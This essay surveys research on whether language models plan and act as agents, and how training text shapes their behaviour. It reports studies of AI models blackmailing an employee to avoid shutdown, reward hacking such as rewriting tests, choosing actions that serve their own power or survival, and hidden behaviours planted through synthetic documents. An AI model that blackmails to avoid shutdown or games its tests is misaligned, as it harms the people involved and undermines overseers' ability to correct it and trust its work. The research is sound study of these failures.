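Rhyming verse is a better test of planning, because the end of one line restricts a word several places ahead. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given a first line about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the team found that a feature representing "rabbit" (a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the word) controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers intervened on such features, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the earlier words to fit.

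Hanna and Ameisen use this experiment to define planning inside a model. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and must also cause it to write a suitable lead-in, which they call backward planning. Reading the future word from the model's activity with a probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning.

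They looked for both kinds in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of the more common "a", because the word after it is "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and the smallest ones always chose "a". Strengthening the internal "accountant" feature made "an" much more likely in models that had failed, so the mid-sized models seem to have had the beginnings of the mechanism.

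The couplets showed less planning. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a different rhyme, the models used it about 40 per cent of the time, but the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the old one. The models showed some backward planning over short phrases such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with model size but rarely extends several tokens ahead, even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

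Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. On general text, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. On couplets, the probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and more of it in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced a model's activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the information was there. These two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout the second.

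A model can write good rhymes by looking back at earlier text when it needs one, and a 70-billion-parameter model may do so while a 27-billion-parameter model plans ahead. It is also unclear how much of the planning comes from next-token training, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was later trained as an assistant and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments were instruction-tuned.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that later training could matter a good deal. In next-token training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so planning ahead helps it more.

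### A path-finding test that next-token training fails

Researchers call this practice of supplying the correct earlier tokens during training "teacher forcing". Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argued that it can prevent a model from learning to plan, and designed a simple problem to demonstrate this.

The problem uses a map shaped like a star, with several separate paths leading out from a central point. A small map might have the paths S–K–T–B and S–M–R–F. The model receives the links in random order (T–B, S–M, R–F, K–T, S–K, M–R), together with a start, S, and a destination, B. It must write out the route S, K, T, B. The only decision is whether to begin with K or M, which is easy to make by tracing the links back from B.

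Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 maps like this. One was a large GPT-2 that had already been trained on ordinary text. On new maps of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about one time in five.

The failure comes from how training presents the answer. When the model has to predict T, it has already been given K, so it only needs to find the link that starts at K. This shortcut works for every step after the first, without considering the destination, so the model could learn to plan only from the first step. Getting that step right requires a chain of internal lookups, and training rewards a chain with one wrong lookup no more than one that is entirely wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. When they supplied a wrong first step, most models followed the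 wrong path to its end almost every time.

The models solved the problem easily when they wrote the route backwards from the destination, because each step is then a single lookup. Some also succeeded on small maps when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier steps and had the models predict the whole route at once.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that fiction poses the same difficulty. An author may invent a backstory to resolve a conflict, and must have it in mind before writing the conflict. A model that sees the conflict and backstory first can learn to predict the resolution without learning why the author chose them. They expected such a model to write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but they did not test this.

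### Replies to the path-finding result

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure and traced part of it to the random order of the links. When each path's links stayed in order and the question came before the map, every training run succeeded with up to five paths. Frydenlund later pointed out that this arrangement allows another trick, because the correct first step is always a fixed number of positions before the destination.

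In a second reply, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) kept the links in random order and found several small changes that make the problem learnable with ordinary next-token training. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier steps in the answer during training. If K is missing, the model must work back from B to find T, which is part of the search it needs for the first step. These methods became less reliable as the maps grew, but they disprove the strong claim that ordinary next-token training cannot solve the problem. Frydenlund considers the conjecture about stories unfounded, or at least extremely limited.

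In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to memorise the links in one large map, instead of giving it a new map in each prompt. They also trained it to find routes to some of the destinations. On maps with up to 50,000 points, the model could then choose the first step to destinations left out of that route training, in some cases with 100 per cent accuracy. While memorising the links, it had come to represent points on the same path as close together, so it could find the right first step by comparing positions instead of following a long chain of links. Models given a new map in the prompt still failed, even when the map was tiny.

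An agent often has to deal with both general patterns and the details of a particular situation. A model could learn how small businesses usually borrow money from thousands of texts, but the lenders, dates and refusals one baker dealt with over a winter would appear only in the model's prompt.

Other researchers have changed what the model predicts or the text it trains on. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success on star-shaped maps when models learn to predict several tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports close to 100 per cent success. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the usual training method but changes the text, copying a later part of the route to an earlier position as a stated subgoal.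 On some longer maps, the resulting model could solve the problem by first writing its own subgoal.

Ordinary next-token training can produce longer internal plans when the task requires them. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained on a path-finding task held information about steps much further ahead.

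### Planning a sentence and planning a month

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. A model that chooses a rhyme at the line break already has all the information it needs, and only its own writing can happen before the line ends. A month-long plan depends on what other people do. The baker could not have settled her plan on the first Monday, because she did not yet know that the miller would not answer or that she would sell only nine subscriptions.

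A model could also keep a month's plan in writing instead of holding it all inside the network. On a star-shaped map, a model that writes the route backwards and then copies it out forwards never has to guess the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that written intermediate steps can make such problems learnable, and the failure they report concerns models that must answer without them. A model working on a long project could similarly write down its plan, reread it each day and change it when something goes wrong, so its internal planning would only need to cover the next step or two.

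The scarcity of long hidden plans in Qwen-3 is therefore only weak evidence that language models cannot manage long projects. The "rabbit" experiment is equally weak evidence that they can, because completing a couplet does not require a model to find out what has changed and revise its plan.

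## From reading about agents to acting as one

Even a perfect log of the baker's winter would not record the tools, deadline and past actions of a model that later tries to raise money for another bakery. Philosophers have long discussed a similar gap between knowing everything about a person and knowing that you are that person.

### Knowing that one is the person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines these as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself. In the 1970s the philosopher John Perry argued that we need them to explain why people act when they do. In one of his examples, a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting believes all morning that it starts at noon, and leaves the office at noon. The belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why the professor leaves then, since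 the professor already held it at eleven. At noon the professor gains a new belief, "it starts now". Perry called "now" an essential indexical here because the belief would no longer explain the action if a clock time replaced the word, and "I" can work in the same way.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), a paper on what language models know about themselves, describes a case in which Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He will not look for the medicine until he thinks, "I might be Brad Pitt."

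David Lewis, another philosopher, imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. They know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which one he is. Lewis concluded that to hold a belief about oneself, or a "de se" belief, is to ascribe a property to oneself. Perry held instead that people can believe the same fact in different ways. On this view, "Brad Pitt is ill" and "I am ill" express the same fact when Pitt thinks them, but only believing it the second way sends him to the medicine cabinet.

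According to Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, the standard view is that these attitudes pose a special problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny this, and the philosopher María de Ponte notes that Perry's 2019 book on the subject is mostly a response to sceptics like them. One of the sceptics' arguments is that ordinary names cause the same problem. For example, Lois Lane may walk past Clark Kent while looking for Superman, and her mistake has nothing to do with her own identity.

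The outcome of that dispute matters little for learning from other people, because on either view the gap adds a step but doesn't prevent it. Pitt must connect the newspaper story to himself before he can use it. That takes one more piece of information, such as the name on a hospital wristband, and then everything he has read about his illness becomes useful. Similarly, someone who reads the baker's log can learn how a borrower with no trading record might proceed, but she then has to notice that she is such a borrower.

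### How a predictor takes the step

The prompt and the program around a language model can provide most of what it needs to go from predicting text about an agent to acting as one. Suppose a programmer writes a prompt that begins "You are raising £40,000 to open a bakery", lists the money in hand and the bank's refusal, and explains how to send an email. The model predicts what that character would write next, and the program sends any email that the prediction contains, whether or not the model represents itself as the fundraiser.

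Next-token training turns the observation that the next letter is "a" directly into the behaviour of writing "a" in that context. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why advanced AI may be hard to control, Steven Byrnes argues that people do nothing like this. Human brains can't turn observations directly into behaviour, because predicting what one will see and hear is a different job from sending commands to one's own muscles. People do copy each other, but Byrnes argues that they do so because they want to. Somebody who watches Ahmed queue and come away with an ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already want ice cream or want to do as others do.

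Byrnes believes that most of what current models can do comes from this kind of copying, and illustrates this with invented numbers. An untrained network might produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training might raise that to 0.1 per cent, tuning on human preferences to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training covers about 95 per cent of the distance. But the later gains matter more to someone who needs the proof, or who needs an agent to get many steps right in a row. Byrnes also expects copying to account for a smaller share of what models can do if reinforcement learning grows enough.

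A prompt can cast the model as a character with abilities the model lacks. If the character has a telephone, the most likely next sentence may be that she rang the bank, even though no call takes place. Programmers partly address this by listing the available tools, but they find it harder to list the model's weaknesses. A model could learn about some of these weaknesses from training text about similar models, if it applies what it has read to its own behaviour.

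### Behaviour learned from descriptions

Berglund and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and LLaMA, which are now several generations old. They invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them, for example that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked in English how Pangolin would answer a question, without letting the model reason in writing first. To succeed, the model had to reply in German.

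Across the seven chatbots, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2 per cent before this training. After training on 300 copies of each description, it scored at most 6 per cent, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, it scored 17 per cent. When the question named only the chatbot's maker, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model scored 9 per cent. Even small models could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but they were worse at doing it.

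Reinforcement learning made the descriptions far more effective. Berglund and colleagues had a small LLaMA model write film reviews as Pangolin. They rewarded positive reviews, and gave a reward ten times as large for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin used German 88 per cent of the time after 500 updates. A model trained without them never discovered the larger reward. Both models could presumably write some German already, so the descriptions only had to make the model more likely to try it.

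*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tests whether reading about a harmful behaviour makes a model more or less likely to adopt it. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the tests that check a program. The researchers used an AI model to write one set of documents saying that Claude often does this and another saying that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. On tasks designed to tempt the models, the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Some smaller models did not respond as expected. Realistic later training removed nearly all of the most harmful behaviour, but the rest persisted in a weaker form.

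Researchers now use this method to deliberately give models specific behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026), which provides models with hidden behaviours to test auditing methods, used 40,000 synthetic documents for each behaviour. Each set of documents was based on a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started earlier, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. About 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. A model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the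 time. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9 per cent, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51 per cent.

Tice and colleagues also tested the model on questions that they had not used to write any documents. On those, the good examples still lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, but the bad ones made no difference. For the other questions, each scenario had on average about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar scenario. These documents are close to worked examples, so the fall from 45 to 9 per cent on these questions is little evidence of what a model can learn from a general description.

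### Descriptions against examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with examples more directly. They invented a trading port where an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on these documents in mid-training, a stage of next-token training on selected text after general pre-training. They then showed each model 8,192 examples of the job in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both principles equally.

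When the two principles conflicted, a model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and one trained on text about costs chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. As with the treasurers in the previous section, two motives could explain the same record, but here the background text determined which one the model acted on. But when the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the opposite principle, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the first model could still state the charter's rules and endorsed them about as much as before.

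Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but never in the examples. Training on the documents raised the rate at which the largest model followed these rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the rules instead of showing clerks applying them. In a second test, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4. Some of its rules for ending lines and naming values appeared in the examples, and others only in the documents. As the models trained on the examples, they followed the document-only rules less often. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, though the pattern recurred across several models.

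A model can also state a belief without learning from later experience as someone with that belief might. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to defend this view, even in a debate. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated situations. It became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents, although the researchers had hoped that seeing cheating as acceptable would prevent this. In models that hadn't read the documents, a short statement in the prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent this wider misbehaviour. Documents that linked cheating to some new ethical stance worked as intended, so Jose and Stastny suggest that training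 on documents can add an association more easily than override one.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports a limit. Researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The documents changed the model's answers to questions close to their subject matter. But when tested as agents, versions trained on documents about good AIs, bad AIs or neither did about equally well overall.

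Anthropic's experiments were more successful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which a model acting as an email agent learns that somebody plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement survived reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmless behaviour, unlike OpenAI's training.

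Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples of the right action can have surprisingly little effect. Ten thousand transcripts of a model declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts that also gave good reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, lowered it to about 1 per cent. The model had applied what it learned from advising someone else to its own choices, which is the step that Pitt's amnesia prevented.

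Models that had learned about an agent from text did not always fully act as that agent. Kutasov and colleagues report that their models, and Claude Opus 4.5, answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model can therefore have learned what Claude would do and still act as a different character if the prompt suggests one.

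These experiments mostly measure single choices or short tasks, and none required a model to pursue a long-term goal such as raising £40,000 by the end of February. They show that text about an agent can change what a model does when it acts, and that later examples can easily undo the change.

### Following the story

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Sceptics about agency in language models make a broader version of this point by comparing a model to a chess program, which reliably finds a way to win but has no reason to consider anything outside the game, including somebody's plan to switch it off. A language model may similarly pursue a goal within a story and ignore the world beyond it.

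The sceptics also argue that training rewards the appearance of purpose. Next-token training favours text that looks like the work of people who achieve things, and human raters favour answers that look useful on a quick reading. Usually, neither process tests whether the text would achieve anything. If so, signs of purpose in a model's output should be treated as weaker evidence of purpose than the same signs in a person. Reinforcement learning on checked results weakens this argument, because a program that only looks correct fails its tests. The argument applies best to base models and models tuned mainly on human ratings.

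Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe apparently goal-directed behaviour in language models as role-play. If a model writes that it wants to survive, they see a system playing a character who wants to survive, or more precisely a mixture of such characters, rather than an agent with its own agenda. The behaviour is unsurprising because the model was trained on a great deal of dialogue by people who want to live. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that this description lets people use words such as "wants" fairly freely without taking them literally. In the 2023 paper, Shanahan and his colleagues focus on base models and acknowledge that the distinction between the system and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

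*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also separates the model from the character it produces, but reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that predicting a person does not usually turn the predictor into that person, since a good predictor keeps track of many possibilities at once. On this view, the friendly character is a mask, and whatever produces it is not very human.

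Others reply that the distinction matters little to whoever receives the blackmail email. The Next Web (2026), commenting on Anthropic's results, argued that the harm is the same even if the AI was only playing an evil AI. The behavioural definition of a goal supports this reply. If a character keeps looking for lenders after each refusal, and a program sends its emails, the character can get a loan whatever the model is underneath. Some sceptics largely agree, accepting that a story with enough connections to the world could have almost any effect on it.

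The two explanations still differ on how far the behaviour extends. A model that follows story logic should do best when events resemble a story. After the third refusal, it may turn to a generous stranger or a moving speech to the bank manager, because stories often do so at that point. It might also drift from the goal when its prompt contains hundreds of pages of invoices, which are rare in stories. A model that pursues the loan itself should handle the invoices as well as the refusals. The blackmail test cannot distinguish between the two models because its events make a very good story.

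### Learning to plan from other people

The comparison with people assumes that human planning has some deeper source than imitation. One argument against this is that people mostly learn planning from each other, as a collection of separate habits. A school-leaver who visits universities may be doing what everyone else in the class does, with little thought about the next forty years. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead may also have picked up the habit from others, since it would be hard to learn from a reward that comes a week after the action. On this view, societies have also had thousands of years to select habits that work, because people copy those who succeed more than those who don't. A new company founder, for instance, takes over a ready-made role that includes setting goals, working long hours and asking for help.

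The evidence for this is mostly introspection and everyday examples, and the claim conflicts with the view, described earlier, that evolution gives people an instinctive grasp of long-term goals. Both could be partly right, since Byrnes's account already includes an inborn wish to fit in, which would explain why people copy one another's plans.

If people learn planning socially, a model that learned it from text would have learned it roughly as people do. It would also benefit from earlier selection, because the advice and routines in its training text are partly those that survived. But a person who copies a founder's habits soon finds out which ones suit her, when a supplier stops answering or the money runs out, whereas next-token training gives a model the habits without that correction.

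## What goes wrong when a predictor acts on its own output

A model that predicts its training text perfectly can still go wrong when it acts. Someone who reads in the baker's log that she applied to a credit union can guess that she is a member of one. A model might write the same application only because such applications are common in its training text. The application then isn't evidence of membership, but when the model reads it back, it may still infer that the baker is a member. This error is called self-delusion, and it happens when a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

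### A prize and a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) demonstrates the error with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A predictor learns from records of many such games, which include the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

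θ is the box with the prize, and *a* is the box that somebody opens. The expert opens each box half the time, so the predictor learns to give each a probability of 1/2. It also learns that an opened box always contains the prize. Both predictions are correct for the expert.

When the predictor plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then predicts the contents from the same records, in which every opened box held a prize, so it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the correct probability is 1/2.

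The two figures come from two ways of updating on an action. Conditioning treats the action as news about what came before it, which makes sense when the person acting knew something. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the expert's probability of opening box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is its probability of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 2.

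Intervention, written do(a), treats the action as something set from outside, which carries no news about what came before. The predictor picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is, so both of those probabilities become ½:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The chance of finding the prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The records alone are not enough to determine which calculation to use. If opening a box made the prize appear inside it, the records would look the same, and any player could expect the prize every time. To use the right calculation, the predictor needs information about whether the prize's position caused the choice of box or the choice caused the position.

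### Losses that raise confidence

With the boxes, the mistake lasts only until the predictor looks inside. Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with less reliable feedback, using five slot machines. One machine pays out 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others pays out 25 per cent of the time. The expert knows which machine is best but is careless, playing it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

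The researchers had a program imitate this expert for twenty rounds without telling it which machine was best. When the program conditioned on its own past choices, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated those choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

Six runs are very few, but the result follows from the odds. The expert plays the best machine six times as often as any particular other one, so a program that treats its own choice as evidence multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is best by six. If the machine then pays nothing, the program should divide those odds by three, because the best machine fails 25 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent. Together these steps double the odds, so the program becomes more confident that it has found the best machine even though it lost. If the program treats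 its choice as an intervention, the choice leaves the odds unchanged and the loss divides them by three.

Something similar can happen in ordinary text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in their writing have usually checked, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

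### When the hidden facts are visible

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that affected both the expert's choice and the result. Suppose the boxes had glass lids and the records described what the expert could see through them. The predictor would learn to open the box with the prize, and it would get no new information from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, but it can be large when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot get more information.

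More recordings of the same kind would not help. Even a collection with every possible sequence of actions and results would omit what the experts knew, and every opened box in it would still contain a prize. Ortega and colleagues describe one remedy, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact watches the model play and says at each step what they would have done. They argue that a developer who has only recordings must make assumptions about what the experts might have known.

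The logs of AI agents record more of what the writer observed than most human writing does, because an agent's prompt and tool outputs contain nearly everything it observed. But the logs omit what the agent remembered from its training. An older model might type a supplier's address from memory, and a newer model trained on that log might learn to type addresses it doesn't know with the same confidence, and so invent one.

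Another remedy is to retrain the predictor on records of its own play. When it picks boxes at random, it finds the prize half the time, so after retraining it assigns probability 1/2 to finding the prize. Douglas and colleagues prove that this works more generally. The hidden fact must be set afresh in each game and the records must contain the real results, but nobody has to reveal the hidden fact. Without real results, retraining can make the problem worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's own text enters a web corpus and the model trains on it again, the retraining will only confirm its delusions.

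Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed at random. They trained a small network on games by experts who knew the whole code, then retrained it on its own games, labelled as successes or failures. Before retraining, the network greatly overestimated the chance that the lock would open. After retraining, D from the formula for expected loss, which measures the gap between the network's predictions and the true probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

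After retraining, the network opened the lock in 17.1 per cent of games, up only slightly from 16.3. Retraining had corrected its predictions but could not provide the last five settings. A network trained only on random moves opened the lock in 0.05 per cent of games, so nearly all of the skill came from the experts' records.

### Expecting a weaker player to take over

Douglas and colleagues describe a second fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. It can occur even when the records leave out nothing about the situation. A model with this fault chooses its next action as if someone less capable will choose the later ones.

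Their example is a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so that is the best plan. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. To make it play well, the researchers ask it what a player who went on to win would do. For the first card, the probabilities are:

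P(diamond first, then a win) = ½ × ¼ = 1/8

P(heart first, then a win) = ½ × ½ = 1/4

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

Most winners began with a heart, so the predictor does the same two times in three. If it begins with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who began with a diamond did so. The predictor is therefore certain to win after a diamond, but its first choice reflects the random players' chance of winning from there, which was 1/4.

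A model with this fault would avoid plans that work only if every later step goes well, which matters for long-horizon tasks. A better predictor would have the same fault, because the prediction about winners is already correct.

Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes the fault. Let q be the probability that the model begins with a diamond. It wins all of those games and half of the rest, so among its wins the odds that it began with a diamond are q to (1 − q)/2, twice the odds across all its games. Each retraining therefore doubles the odds.

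| Training | Chance of beginning with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players' games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One retraining on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Two retrainings | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Three retrainings | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The random players win only 3/8 of their games, so the model does better than the players it learned from right from the start. It then keeps improving without new human data.

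### How far the cure extends

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to the best possible policy, under some strong assumptions. The game must have a fixed start and a limited number of situations, actions and rounds, and it must end in either success or failure. The player must see everything relevant to the situation. The original players must give every action some chance in every situation, since retraining cannot increase a probability of zero. Each new model must also match the winning games of the previous one exactly.

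The proof applies after unlimited retraining and sets no upper bound on the number of games needed. If a task required thirty correct choices in a row between two options, random players would succeed about once in a billion attempts, leaving almost no wins to learn from. Human text could help a lot, because people who open bakeries do much better than random players.

The researchers also tested retraining in noughts and crosses, using a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the moves of a player who goes on to achieve a stated result. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, prompted it to play as a winner against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first retraining and 0.83 after the second. When it went second, its average score rose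 from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first retraining and didn't change after the second.

The model improved, mostly in the first round of retraining, but fell short of a perfect player, which would score close to 1 when going first. Measured incoherence fell after the first retraining and rose after the second. It ended above its starting value when the model went first and below it when the model went second. This is consistent with the proof, which shows a decline only in the long run. No experiment in the paper used a full-sized language model. In reinforcement learning as developers practise it, a model also acts and learns from the results, so this training could reduce both faults, although it differs from the paper's procedure in many ways.

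### How small errors add up

Real models also make ordinary mistakes, and a long task gives them more chances to do so. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half when

n = ln(½) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 693 steps. People often cite this compounding of errors as a reason to expect models to fail at long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to argue that an improvement too small to notice on a short test can make a model capable of much longer tasks.

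The formula doesn't account for an agent repairing its mistakes. If one step in a hundred goes wrong but the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand ruins the task, and the agent has even odds of completing about 693 steps instead of 69. Even a failure the agent can't undo doesn't always end the plan. After the bank refused her, the baker could still look for another lender.

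Data from real tasks seemed at first to fit the simple formula. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had measured how success falls as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time skilled people need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at tasks of 59 minutes, so a constant rate would predict 80 per cent success at about 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord took the fit as a sign that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

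In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that, for every model, a falling failure rate fitted the data better than a constant one. If the failure rate does fall, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate formula predicts, and worse on short ones.

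However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Some tasks are harder for AI than others of the same length. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant high risk of failure per minute, and the other half a constant low risk. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier half, so the overall curve flattens as if the risk fell with time. The curve could flatten this way even if the risk rose during every task.

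Zhao then tested whether steps become less reliable when they belong to a longer task. The task was a chain of small calculations, and the 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model's reliability on the same step can therefore vary with the task, so multiplying scores from short tests can overestimate how well it will do on a long one.

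### A long sum with the plan supplied

A model might fail at a long task because it plans badly, lacks knowledge, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the last of these with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common words. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

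Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning in writing first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Its reliability must have fallen as it went on, because it began well above the constant rate of about 95.5 per cent per turn that would give that result. The models could look up numbers and add pairs almost perfectly, and had most trouble when they had to do both and keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same family kept a counter successfully when they only had to add one each time.

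To find out why reliability fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers. When the history contained correct answers, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy, but the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Adding more wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning.

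One explanation is that next-token training rewards accurate prediction, and a transcript full of wrong sums is evidence that its author gets sums wrong. An accurate predictor would therefore assign a higher probability to further mistakes. This resembles self-delusion, except that the hidden fact is about the author instead of the outside world. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, based on models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text.

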